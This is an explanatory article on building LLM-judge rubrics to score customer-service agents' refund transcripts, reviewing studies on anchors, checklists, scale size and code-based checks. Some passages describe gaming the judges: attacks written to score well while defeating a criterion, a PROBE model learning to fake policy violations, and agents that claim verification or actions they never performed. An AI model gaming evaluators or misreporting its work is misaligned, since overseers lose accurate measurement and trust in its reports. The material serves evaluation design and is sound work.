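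The shop also gives each case a single score, the average of the three dimensions. In an average, good conduct on one dimension can hide a serious breach on another. An agent that waives the fee and refunds $200 gets a 2 for its decision, but if it verified the customer and told her the truth, it averages 4. The shop therefore caps the case score at 2 if the case ends with money paid against policy or to someone whose identity the agent never verified.

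Finally, the shop's rubric has the judge enter "not applicable" for required checks if the agent never called the refund tool, because the policy requires no identity check when an agent correctly refuses a late return. The average then covers only the other two dimensions.

A judge that couldn't mark a case as not applicable would have to enter a number, and a default of 5 would inflate the agent's average. Suppose an agent averages 3 for required checks on 40 refunds, and another 60 cases involve no refund. Giving those 60 cases a 5 would raise its average from 3.0 to 4.2.

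### Trying the rubric on transcripts

Before scoring anything, the shop can borrow the retranslation step by shuffling the 15 descriptions, removing their labels and asking a few supervisors to match each one to its dimension and score. If the supervisors misplace a description, the LLM judge may well misread it too.

Then two people independently score a batch of real transcripts. Here are five short ones. The first customer asks on day 40, after the return window has closed. The other four want to return opened $200 headphones on day 22.

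| What the agent does | Decision | Required checks | Statements | Case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the day-40 return and gives the right reason | 5 | Not applicable | 5 | 5 |
| Verifies identity, promises $200, sees that the fee applies, corrects itself and refunds $170 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Verifies identity, then refunds $200 because the customer complains about the fee, and tells her the amount | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 (capped; average 4) |
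| Refunds $170, then verifies identity, and says the shop keeps 15% of every return | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Asks for an email address and order number, sees that both match the order, and refunds $170 | 5 | 5 or 2 | 5 | 5 or 2 |

The two readers disagree about the last transcript. One thinks the agent verified the customer by matching the email address and order number, so she gives required checks a 5. The other sees that the agent never used the shop's identity tool, which sends the customer a code. He decides that the agent started verification but didn't finish it, so he gives required checks a 2. That score triggers the cap, so he gives the whole case a 2, while she gives it a 5.

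Both readers were careful, and the fault lies in the word "verified". The shop decides that only the tool counts, because anyone who has seen the order confirmation knows the email address and order number. It rewrites the anchors:

- **5:** The identity tool returned "verified" before the agent first called the refund tool.
- **4:** The agent called the refund tool too early, but the software blocked the call and no money moved before the identity tool returned "verified".
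- **3:** The identity tool returned "verified" only after the refund.
- **2:** The agent made the refund and called the identity tool, but the tool never returned a result.
- **1:** The agent made the refund and never called the identity tool, or the tool returned "not verified".

The cap needs the same change. Both readers now give the transcript a 1 for required checks, and the cap limits the case score to 2.

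The shop could instead have accepted a matching email address and order number, which would have given the agent a 5. Either version would settle the disagreement, so the shop has to choose the rule it wants. It should also add that rule to the policy the agent reads. Otherwise, the judge will mark the agent down for breaking a rule the agent was never given.

Trials also reveal conduct that no anchor describes. In this draft, the decision score is unclear for an agent that passes a routine return to a supervisor who has nothing to decide. The shop has to assign that conduct to a level and then score a fresh batch.

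### Do observable boundaries help judges agree?

The repaired anchors for required checks have observable boundaries, meaning that an event visible in the transcript separates each score from the next. Gupta and Chandwani had the same judges score agents with a rubric of this kind and with vaguer anchors. The agents did front-end coding, which required them to inspect a design file, build the web pages and check the result. The judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, scored the agents' working process from 1 to 5.

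A language model wrote the first rubric, which had eight dimensions (the paper calls each one a rubric) and generic anchors running from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Front-end specialists wrote the second, which had four dimensions and anchors that cited evidence in the transcript. For example, one boundary between score levels depended on whether the agent had created a file of the design's colours, fonts and spacing before it built any components. The judges applied both rubrics to the same 92 runs.

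| Judges compared (quadratic weighted kappa) | Eight model-written dimensions | Four expert-written dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mean of the three pairs | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The average variance between the judges' scores also fell, from 0.25 to 0.10. This makes the gain in kappa more convincing, because a wider spread of scores can raise kappa but would not reduce this variance.

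It is much less clear that the anchors caused the gain, because the authorship, the number of dimensions and the wording all changed at once. For instance, the old rubric had separate dimensions for extracting images and icons, and merging such narrow dimensions might have raised agreement even with vague anchors. To isolate the effect of the wording, the same experts would have to write both generic and observable anchors for the same four dimensions.

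Nearly all of the gain in agreement also came from the two pairs of judges that include Gemini. Claude and GPT agreed with each other about as well under the generic anchors as under the observable ones, so the new rubric may mainly have moved Gemini's scores closer to those of the other two. The three judges were still not equally strict, as Gemini's average scores were 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than GPT's, depending on the agent.

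The wording of the levels may help explain why agreement differed among the four expert-written dimensions. Agreement was highest, at 0.67, for build verification, where a 3 means that the code compiled and a 4 means that the agent also opened a preview and fixed something it saw. It was lowest, at 0.34, for component architecture, where a 4 requires the agent to have planned in advance and covered every variant. Judges may well differ over what counts as a plan. However, this comparison covers only four dimensions, and the published anchors have a different version number from the rubric used in the agreement test.

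The build-verification anchor is flawed because an agent whose page is right the first time has nothing to fix and so can't earn a 4. The shop would make the same mistake if it gave a 5 only to agents that corrected a customer's misunderstanding, since many customers already understand the fee.

Gupta and Chandwani also compared the judges with one domain expert, who made 135 side-by-side comparisons of finished pages without knowing which agent had built them and rated quality on a five-point scale. Across many runs, the expert and the judges agreed that the agents built on Claude Code and Codex beat the one built on Gemini CLI. On single runs, they hardly agreed. The expert's kappa was 0.08 with a judge that scored the finished pages and 0.06 with the judges that scored the process.

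But the expert looked at finished pages, and a sound process can still produce a poor page, so the 0.06 comes from comparing scores for a process with scores for a page. That mismatch doesn't explain the 0.08, but that figure comes from a separate judge that compared screenshots using a different rubric. Neither figure comes from directly testing the observable anchors against a person who has read the same transcripts. The eight model-written dimensions have no matching human comparison either, so it isn't known whether the new rubric brought the judges closer to the expert.

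The study therefore gives some evidence that rewriting a rubric can make judges agree more with one another, but it doesn't show that their scores became more accurate. Its other setting was course content, so both settings are very different from refunds.

A rubric can describe every level and still leave the boundaries between levels unobservable. In the course-content rubric, a 3 for visual design means "acceptable visual quality" and a 4 means "professional appearance". The scale is fully anchored, but the judge still has to decide where acceptable ends and professional begins. The three-point version of the same scale ranked the agents in the same order.

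### Testing and repairing a criterion

Roy and colleagues work on the fault that the two readers found, where a criterion sounds reasonable but lets a judge award the wrong score. In their own example, a judge that has to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers gives a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window, when the policy allows only 30 days for electronics. They test whether a criterion is well formed with five yes-or-no questions:

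- Does it measure a single behaviour?
- Are its conditions free of contradictions?
- Can a judge assess it from the material supplied?
- Are the conditions for high and low scores concrete enough to apply?
- Is it clear when the criterion applies and what counts as meeting it?

Three language models vote on each question. The anchor "The agent handles refunds correctly and politely" would fail the first question, because an agent can be polite while paying the wrong amount. The shop's original anchor about verifying identity would probably fail the fourth question, because it didn't specify what counts as verification.

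To fix weak criteria, a language model chooses from seven kinds of repair. Applied to the headphones rubric, they would look like this:

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Headphones version |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability gate | The judge scores cases that the criterion does not concern | Score required checks only if the agent called the refund tool |
| Do-not-reward clause | The judge gives credit for surface features | Do not reward apologies or a long explanation of the fee |
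| Maximum-score cap | A case scores well despite a serious breach | No score above 2 if an unauthorised refund stands |
| Decomposition | One criterion mixes several qualities | Score the decision and the statements separately |
| Observable rewrite | Abstract wording invites different readings | Replace "verified the customer" with "the identity tool returned 'verified'" |
| Warning about a known trick | The judge has fallen for something similar before | "I have verified your identity" does not count without a tool result |
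| Non-compensation rule | Minor strengths make up for a central failure | If the decision scores below 3, the case score cannot exceed 2 |

Roy and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated attack. One model read each criterion and wrote 500 responses designed to score well on it while defeating its purpose. A judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored them from 0 to 10. An attack counted as successful if it scored at least 7 and a third model, which didn't see the score, confirmed that it was an exploit. The success rate fell from 46.4% before the repairs to 36.0% afterwards. Agreement between judges hardly changed: Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) went from 0.531 to 0.519. When the team accepted a larger loss of agreement, to 0.488, the success rate fell to 29.9%.

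These rates are approximate because the third model made mistakes. In a check on 42 high-scoring responses, it labelled 22 as exploits, and a majority of three human annotators agreed with 16 of those labels. The repairs were also applied in combinations, so the fall can't be credited to caps or any other single repair.

The setting differs from policy scoring. The criteria came from general preference data, in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers, and included advice such as putting comparisons in a table. The study used a 0-to-10 scale without a set of five described levels, and it scored no agent transcripts. Roy and colleagues also say they don't target rules meant to override preferences, such as hard policy constraints. A refund limit is such a rule because it applies whether or not customers like it. The results make the repairs worth trying on a policy rubric, but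 the 10-point fall doesn't show how much the repairs would help there.

Their data also show that a well-formed criterion can still measure the wrong thing. The original criteria passed an average of 4.2 of the five tests, and judges using them predicted people's preferred answers with 65.0% accuracy. Repairing the criteria against exploits barely changed this (64.9%). Dropping criteria that tended to favor the answers people rejected raised accuracy to 68.6%, although the remaining criteria passed fewer tests, 3.8 on average. In the simpler of two prompt formats, all three judges were 2.4 to 2.8 points more accurate with no rubric than with the original criteria.

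Each repair adds words, and a rubric that gains a clause after every disagreement soon becomes hard to apply. Roy and colleagues limit a repaired criterion to 150 words, two do-not-reward clauses and one applicability gate. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as judges of essays and of how well responses followed instructions. More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with human graders, which gives some reason for such limits. Added context and examples tended to raise agreement.

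Precise wording can also make a criterion easier to exploit. Attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time against the more specific criteria before repair, compared with 33.0% against broad ones such as helpfulness and clarity. Roy and colleagues explain that a specific criterion gives the attacker a clear target. If the criterion requires evidence-based claims, the attacker can write something that looks like a citation.

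If a shop trains or tunes its customer-service agent on the judge's scores, the agent may learn to produce whatever the anchors mention, even if it never sees the rubric. Anchors for required checks are safer when they depend on what the tools returned than on what the agent said, because an agent can easily learn to write "I have verified your identity" but can't write the identity tool's result.

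## Five levels compared with pass/fail checks

An anchor such as "the identity tool returned 'verified' before the agent first called the refund tool" is close to a yes-or-no question. The shop could replace the five levels with pass/fail checks, one for each clause of its policy. Some commercial tools work this way. IBM's documentation for its agent platform describes a judge that passes or fails an agent on each criterion the company writes, then averages the results.

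### One transcript scored both ways

One of the shop's trial transcripts scored 5, 3 and 3 on the five-level rubric, an average of 3.7, because the agent verified the customer only after the $170 refund and told her that the shop keeps 15% of every return. A checklist for the same transcript might look like this:

| Check | Answer | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Was any refund for a return requested within 30 days of delivery? | Yes | The order record puts the request on day 22 |
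| Did the refund equal the price minus any fee due? | Yes | The refund call was for $170 on a $200 item |
| Did the identity tool return "verified" before the first refund call? | No | The refund call comes first |
| Did a supervisor approve every exception? | Yes | The agent made no exception |
| Was everything the agent said about the rules true? | No | "We keep 15% of every return" |
| Did the agent take every action it claimed? | Yes | The tool calls match its messages |

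Each "No" is tied to one clause and one place in the transcript, so a developer knows what to fix. She can't learn this from the 3.7 average, because an agent that handled the return perfectly but falsely claimed to have emailed a receipt would get 5, 5 and 1, which also average 3.7.

The checklist doesn't show how serious a failure is. An agent that never checked the customer's identity would get the same six answers as this one, although its refund could have gone to a thief. The five-level rubric gives that agent a 1 for required checks and caps the whole case at 2. The checklist can also hide progress. If an agent that never verified identity is updated to verify every customer after the refund, its score for required checks rises from 1 to 3, but the third checklist answer is still "No" in every case.

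### How much do extra levels add?

More levels should also produce fewer ties, and Gupta and Chandwani tested this on their AI-made course videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same chapters on anchored three-point and five-point scales. In 275 comparisons between two agents' chapters, ties fell from 74 on the three-point scale to 38 on the five-point scale. Human experts had judged 36 of the 275 comparisons to be ties.

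The paper also reports that the confidence intervals around the agents' average scores were 38% tighter with the five-point scale, but that figure is only for Codex. The intervals for the other two agents shrank by 26% and 28%. The ranking of the agents did not change. The extra levels broke ties, but often in favor of the chapter the experts had not preferred. The judge's agreement with the experts rose from 46.5% to 52.0%, but kappa rose only from 0.07 to 0.08, barely better than chance.

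*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment comparing three numeric ranges. It used 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and general chat. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) scored all 150 items on each range. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the judges' average, using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and falls if one set is consistently higher.

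| Range | Agreement between humans and judges (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Overall, agreement was 0.048 higher with the 0–5 range than with 0–10, and only 0.013 higher than with 0–100. The 0–5 range was best on four of the six benchmarks, while 0–100 was best for sentence similarity and 0–10 for chat. Agreement varied far more by task than by range. With 0–5, it ran from 0.52 on chat to 0.91 on sentence similarity.

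This result only weakly supports a 1-to-5 rubric. A 0–5 scale has six whole-number levels, and the raters could also give fractions such as 3.5. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers raters could use, so it can't show how many described levels a rubric should have.

A later comparison slightly favours finer scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten more recent judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each on two seven-point scales (1 to 7 and −3 to 3) and two finer ones (0 to 1 and 0 to 100). After all ratings were converted to a seven-point scale, the judges were off by an average of 0.44 points per sentence on the finer scales and 0.55 on the coarser ones. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale,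 perhaps because judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. The problem shrank when the instructions described each level, which is some evidence for anchors.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a five-point scale modestly improved judges' reliability on qualities such as the coherence of a chat reply, and that seven points did not consistently improve it further. Five levels therefore seem reasonable, though not special. The extra levels help only if the judge uses them, and judges often give mostly high scores.

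Going from two levels to three seems to reduce agreement only slightly. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, judges agreed on 94.1% of verdicts when the options were satisfied or unsatisfied, and on 92.3% when they also had to separate "contradicted" from "unsatisfied". Kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.82. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' tool calls, recommends keeping a middle verdict because removing it completely changed the ranking of the judges. But the conversion to two levels counted every middle verdict as correct, which favored the judges that used it most. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence that the middle verdicts were informative, and mainly shows that careless conversion can distort results.

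### Checking one clause at a time

The best argument for pass/fail checks is that people can inspect them. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian chats, argues that a single overall score forces the judge to weigh many qualities at once, while a verdict on one criterion is easier to obtain. Such a verdict is also easier to dispute. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 applications against 36 rules of a lending policy and found 11 of 13 known exceptions. In one of the two misses, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application had already disclosed it. A reviewer can find and correct that error in a minute, whereas if the model had only given the application a 4, she would have had to reconstruct its reasons.

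Separate checks also show which part of a rubric is failing. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), agreement between a human and several models ranged from about 10% on one question to nearly 100% on others, and the researchers used the questions with the lowest agreement to guide their revisions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails each checklist item. The shop could do the same for its identity check if people had labelled enough cases.

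Fixed checks can also increase agreement between judges. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, the correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a fixed checklist replaced scores on a few abstract dimensions. Those dimensions had no anchors, so the gain doesn't show that a checklist beats a well-anchored scale. The paper also did not yet include a comparison of the judges with human experts.

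#### Can judges verify a single check?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 LLM judges on 2,458 items. Each item pairs one yes-or-no requirement with either a research report (1,615 items) or the transcript of a coding agent (843 items). Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. They scored the judges on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied requirements that a judge passes and the share of unsatisfied ones that it fails, so guessing scores 50%.

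The best judge for reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7% against the final labels, and the best for transcripts, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on transcripts, so the top judges were about as good as a person. On requirements from system and project rules, which are the closest to a business policy, scores ranged from 55.2% for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

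These figures apply to well-written checks, because the team had removed requirements that were ambiguous, subjective or made up of several independent conditions. IBM's sample criterion, "Did the agent follow proper security and eligibility procedures?", combines at least two conditions, so the team might have removed it.

Judges mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as full compliance or by adding requirements that weren't in the rubric. In the paper's example of the first error, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent rightly refuses, but reveals a hidden instruction while explaining why. The check is whether the agent kept its instructions private, and the judge passes the agent because it protected the key.

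Giving the judge several checks at once saves money but can make it much less accurate. Peng and colleagues tested this with six judges on a fifth of their data. For research reports, the changes in accuracy were small and mixed. For coding transcripts, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five checks, often by ten points or more. The six judges did not include the two top-scoring ones, so the best models may lose less accuracy.

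Asking the shop's six questions separately means the judge reads the transcript six times. For an average coding transcript in this study, of about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), that comes to nearly 300,000 tokens. A refund conversation is usually much shorter, so separate questions would use fewer tokens, and combining the checks might lose less accuracy. A five-level rubric may also lose accuracy when the judge scores all its dimensions in one call, but Peng and colleagues tested only pass/fail items.

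#### Small errors add up

If an agent must pass every check, each extra check makes the judge more likely to fail correct work. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct outputs will pass all ten. At the same error rate, about 74% of the agent's correct cases would pass the shop's six checks.

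The same study compared pass/fail checks with 1-to-5 scores. Agents wrote reports on security problems that the researchers had planted in invented cloud systems, so the researchers knew which reports were correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 24 correct and 48 flawed reports using the same checks in three forms, and it caught every flawed report with each form.

| How the judge applied the checks | Correct reports passed: 6 checks written by hand | Correct reports passed: 12 checks written by a model |
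|---|---|---|
| A separate yes or no for each | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| All together, as one paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| A score of 1 to 5 for each, with 4 as a pass | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Using five levels instead of pass/fail checks made little difference. The model-written checks failed nearly everything because they required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing a problem. But this experiment converted the 1-to-5 scores back into passes and fails, which discards the information that the extra levels are meant to keep. It shows that the two designs can reach the same verdict, but it doesn't test whether the scores rank the flawed reports by seriousness.

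Splitting a judgement into small checks can also make it worse. When Asgari and colleagues had a judge look for unsupported claims in answers and summaries using ten separate checks, it passed only 41% of the texts that people had considered faithful. With the same ten checks combined in one paragraph, it passed 75%, because it no longer failed an otherwise sound text over a single borderline inference. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that an overall rubric beat a breakdown into small claims by 7 to 16 points for all four judges on one dataset. The rubric's advantage was smaller on a second dataset, and the breakdown did at least as well on a third. Both studies concern whether a text is supported by its sources, where small departures are often harmless. Whether an agent made a refund before checking the customer's identity is much less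 open to interpretation.

### Checking a sequence without a judge

Some clauses don't need a judge. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a benchmark of 703 simulated support conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. It represents each company procedure as a graph of tasks, connected by arrows that carry conditions. After a risk assessment, for example, the agent must take one path if the tool returns "acceptable" and another if it returns "high". The researchers set what the tools return in advance, so they know exactly which calls a compliant agent will make and in which order.

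A program then scores each conversation:

- If any tool call is missing, extra or out of order, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score is the number of correct values the agent supplied to its tools, divided by the number expected.

An agent's final score is its average over all conversations. GPT-4o scored 0.56 with the whole procedure in one prompt and 0.72 when software gave it one task at a time.

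This method suits policy clauses about the order of steps, branches that depend on a tool's result, and the values passed in a tool call. It can also test whether an agent stops when it should. In some JourneyBench conversations, a tool fails or the customer can't supply an account number, and the expected sequence ends there. The method can't test whether the agent explained a fee truthfully or kept a promise that involved no tool.

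The scoring rule also ranks the seriousness of errors in a way the shop might not want. Suppose the expected sequence for the headphones is an order lookup (order number), an identity check (customer number) and a refund (order number and amount), which makes four values in total. An agent that makes all three calls in order but refunds $200 gets three values right and scores 0.75. An agent that refunds the correct $170 before the identity check scores 0, as would one that never checked or one that made an extra, harmless lookup. Rabinovich and colleagues' search for skipped lookups is less strict, since any earlier call that supplied the necessary fact counts.

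Low scores aren't always the agent's fault. The language model playing the customer sometimes invented a payment method or ended the conversation before the procedure was complete.

### Combining the two designs

Balaji and colleagues themselves used a judge for what the program could not see, with yes-or-no questions about tone and clarity. A company can go further and sort its whole policy by the kind of evidence that each clause needs. *interwhen* (2026), a system for checking a model's work as it proceeds, draws the line between rules such as "always prefer option A by default" and vague ones such as "respond as soon as possible" or "prioritize customer satisfaction". For the shop, the result might be as follows, if its policy also tells agents to explain fees clearly:

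| Clause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days | Code compares the two dates |
| Identity verified before any refund | Code compares the order of two tool calls |
| Exceptions only with a supervisor's approval | Code looks for a logged approval |
| 15% fee on opened items | A judge decides whether the item counts as opened, then code checks the amount |
| True statements about the rules | A judge passes or fails the agent's statements |
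| Clear explanation of the fee | A judge gives a score from 1 to 5 |

*PROBE* (2026) shows why a judge shouldn't do work that code can do. It trains a model to provoke customer-facing agents into breaking policy, with programs checking some rules and an LLM judge checking four others. One of the judged rules forbade changing a customer's data without confirmation. The violations of this rule that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a code check of the same rule confirmed none of them. The model had learned to produce conversations that only looked like violations to the judge. However, *PROBE* acknowledges that fixed rules in code may miss real violations.

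*NOMOS* (2026) ran into both problems when it turned customer-service policies into code. Its two sets of rules covered 16 and 11 clauses. A judge given the full policy flagged 14 further actions that the code had allowed, under clauses that nobody had encoded, such as a ban on changing a flight's origin or destination. But the judge was wrong about structural clauses in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the code. Each method caught errors that the other missed, which is a good reason to have a judge read the whole policy even when code checks the hard rules.

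When a judge must apply a hard rule, its instructions can still require evidence. In *PolicyGuard*, the second model must mark each requirement "MET" or "NOT MET", rely only on values that a tool has confirmed, and mark any required action it can't find as "NOT MET". In the strict version, a single "NOT MET" blocks the agent's action.

A mixed design still needs a rule for combining its parts. The shop can keep its existing score cap, so that a clear explanation never makes up for a refund to an unverified person.

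### Is a checklist also a graded scale?

One could object that the choice is an illusion. As soon as a company adds up its yes-or-no answers, it has a graded scale again, and the only difference is that the weights are written down. *OpenBioRQ* gives the formula. If v is 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, and w is the weight of that check, then

score = Σ wv / Σ w

IBM's plain average is the same formula with every weight equal to 1. On the shop's checklist, the agent that verified the customer late and misdescribed the fee passes four of six checks, or 67%. An agent that verified her properly but waived the $30 fee without approval also passes four of six. Its one mistake fails two checks, because the refund was the wrong amount and no supervisor had approved an exception. The five-level rubric gives the first agent 3.7 and the second 2.

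The weights in a checklist are less explicit than they look. Overlapping checks count one mistake twice, and splitting a clause into two checks doubles its weight, even if nobody intended that. The rule for combining answers can also matter more than the wording of the checks. In one of Asgari and colleagues' tests, a rubric that required every check to pass accepted 5.6% of correct reports. Three rounds of rewording did not change that rate, but allowing one failed check raised it to 69.4%.

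The objection is nonetheless right about anchors with observable boundaries. The shop's five levels for required checks can be rebuilt from four questions:

1. Did the identity tool ever return "verified"?
2. If so, did it do so before any money moved?
3. Did it also do so before the first refund call?
4. If it never returned "verified", did the agent call it and get no result?

A response scores 5 if the answers to the first three questions are all "Yes", 4 if only the third is "No", and 3 if the second is "No". If the tool never returned "verified", the response scores 2 for a "Yes" to the fourth question and 1 for a "No". Code can answer all four questions and look up the score, so the shop can still tell a late check from a missing one, and anyone who disputes a 3 can see which answer produced it.

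Pass/fail checks don't work for the clarity of an explanation, because no short list of events separates a 3 from a 4. The studies of unsupported claims also suggest that splitting such a judgement into small checks can make it less accurate. The case for having the judge itself choose among five levels is strongest for clauses that need this kind of judgement.

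## How the judge turns a transcript into a score

The judge has no memory of the shop or of earlier cases, so everything it needs has to be in the prompt, the text that the shop's software sends it for each case.

### Scoring one transcript

The trial transcript that scored 5, 3 and 3 has five log entries. The customer asks to return her opened headphones (entry 1). An order lookup returns a price of $200 and a delivery date 22 days earlier (entry 2). The refund tool pays out $170 (entry 3), and the identity tool returns "verified" only afterward (entry 4). The agent tells the customer about the refund and adds that the shop keeps 15% of every return (entry 5).

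The software first assembles the prompt from four parts: the return policy in force on that day, the full log with tool results, any case facts missing from the log (such as the date of the request), and the rubric. The judge then has to:

1. Find the clauses that apply. The return window, the fee and the identity check all matter here. The clause about supervisors doesn't, because the agent made no exception.
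2. Look for evidence on each clause and note the entry where it appears.
3. Compare the evidence with the anchors and choose the level that fits, or the lower one if two fit.
4. Return a score and a reason for each dimension in a fixed format.

| Dimension | Evidence | Matching anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Price and date in entry 2, $170 refund in entry 3 | The case ends as the policy requires | 5 |
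| Required checks | Refund in entry 3, "verified" in entry 4 | "Verified" came only after the refund | 3 |
| Statements | "15% of every return" in entry 5 | False statement about a rule that did not affect this return | 3 |

The fixed format is usually JSON, a way of writing labelled fields that programs can read. For required checks, the judge might return:

`{"reason": "Refund in entry 3, 'verified' in entry 4", "score": 3}`

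A program can then reject output that has a missing field or a score of 3.5, calculate the average, and apply the cap, so the judge does no arithmetic. A reviewer can use the entry numbers to confirm quickly that the events the judge cited happened.

The four steps are only instructions, however. A judge can settle on a score first and then write a plausible reason for it.

### Missing and surplus information

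Software often shortens long logs to save money or to fit a model's input limit. Suppose it drops the result of the identity check in entry 4. The judge sees a refund followed by an identity call with no result, which matches the shop's anchor for a 2. The cap also applies, because nothing shows that the agent verified the customer. The case score falls from 3.7 to 2, although the agent did nothing differently. To prevent this, the shop can leave a marker wherever it removes text and let the judge answer that it can't tell.

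If the policy is missing, the judge has to rely on what it learned about shops in training. It might expect a full refund for opened goods and mark the correct $170 as an error. It also couldn't know that "15% of every return" is false. An outdated copy of the policy can cause the same errors and is harder to notice, because the judge will cite real clauses.

Information the agent didn't have can also mislead the judge. Suppose the case file includes a warehouse report, written a week after the agent's decision, which found that the customer had never opened the headphones and was owed $200. The agent had only the customer's word that she had opened them. A judge that reads the report may fail a decision that was right on the evidence the agent had.

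### Two published prompts

Laskar and colleagues print a sanitised version of the prompt for Dialpad's judges. The judge receives the agent's instructions (including the policy), the test scenario's goal and success criteria, the list of tools, the full conversation and the rule-based checker's findings. It isn't told which model played the agent. It must give the five 1-to-5 scores, classify the outcome of the task and flag any action the agent claimed to have taken but didn't.

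The two scores that deal most directly with policy are workflow adherence, which covers whether the agent took the prescribed steps in the right order, and guardrail compliance, which covers whether it refused forbidden requests, protected private data and verified identity where required. Neither scale is anchored, because the prompt has a question for each dimension but doesn't describe any of the five levels. The late identity check in the headphones case could lower both scores, but the prompt doesn't specify by how much. Whether a conversation reaches the pass mark of 4 therefore depends on how the judge itself distinguishes a 3 from a 4. No score or flag in the prompt clearly covers the false statement about the fee, because the flag is only for claimed actions and communication quality is about matters such as brevity and repetition.

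If a scenario doesn't test a guardrail, the judge has to give guardrail compliance a 5. All five judges gave this dimension their highest average score. Laskar and colleagues attribute that to outright violations being rare, but the automatic 5s probably contributed.

The prompt also has a rule for facts the agent never saw, because the judge sees the success criteria and the agent may not. The judge may hold the agent responsible only for information in its instructions or tool results. If success depended on any other fact, the judge must not lower the agent's scores for workflow adherence or tool-use correctness because the agent missed it. The judge still scores task completion on the outcome and notes the limitation in its explanation. The warehouse report could therefore affect the headphones agent's task completion score but not its workflow score.

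The second prompt comes from Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*. The team works at ByteDance and built its benchmark, OlaBench, from real customer-service data. Its judge scores a single reply, given the service policy, the earlier dialogue and the customer's current question. It has to consider four things:

- Workflow: did the agent take the right steps and collect the required information?
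- Authorisation: did it stay within its powers and avoid promising too much?
- Wording: did it use required phrases, avoid prohibited ones and keep to the right tone?
- Output: did it follow the format and protect privacy and safety?

All four go into one score from 1 to 5. Breaches of safety "red lines" get the minimum score.

This scale is only loosely anchored. A 5 means fully compliant and the best of the competing replies, so a fully compliant reply can miss a 5 when another agent's reply is better. A 4 means "core workflow correct with minor issues", and a 3 means "meets basic requirements with minor issues". A 2 is for clear violations or major omissions, and a 1 is for serious violations or red-line breaches. The judge has to decide for itself when a clear violation becomes a serious one, and that decision would determine whether the late identity check earns a 2 or a 1.

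| | Dialpad | OlaBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge scores | A whole conversation | One reply |
| Scores for policy | Separate 1-to-5 scores for workflow and guardrails | One 1-to-5 score |
| Described levels | None | All five, in one general line each |
| Order of the answer | Scores, then explanation | Analysis and reason, then score |

Gao and colleagues used almost the same five lines for tool calling but wrote much fuller descriptions for dialogue quality. The judge agreed no more closely with human experts on dialogue quality than on the other two measures. On samples of 200 cases, the rank correlation between judge and experts was 0.89 for policy compliance, 0.91 for tool calling and 0.87 for dialogue quality. Dialogue quality may be harder to score, so the lower correlation doesn't show that detailed anchors are useless.

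### Choices in designing the prompt

#### One dimension per call, or all together

Dialpad's judge scores every dimension in one call, with an instruction not to let a high score on one inflate another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested whether judges give the same scores when rating dimensions together as when rating each one alone. For three dimensions of general instruction-following, each scored from 1 to 5, three Qwen3 models gave the same score both ways only 70% to 72% of the time. All three scores matched for only 41% of the answers. The judges almost always repeated their verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, so chance variation doesn't explain the differences. In one example, changing only the order of the criteria flipped a verdict.

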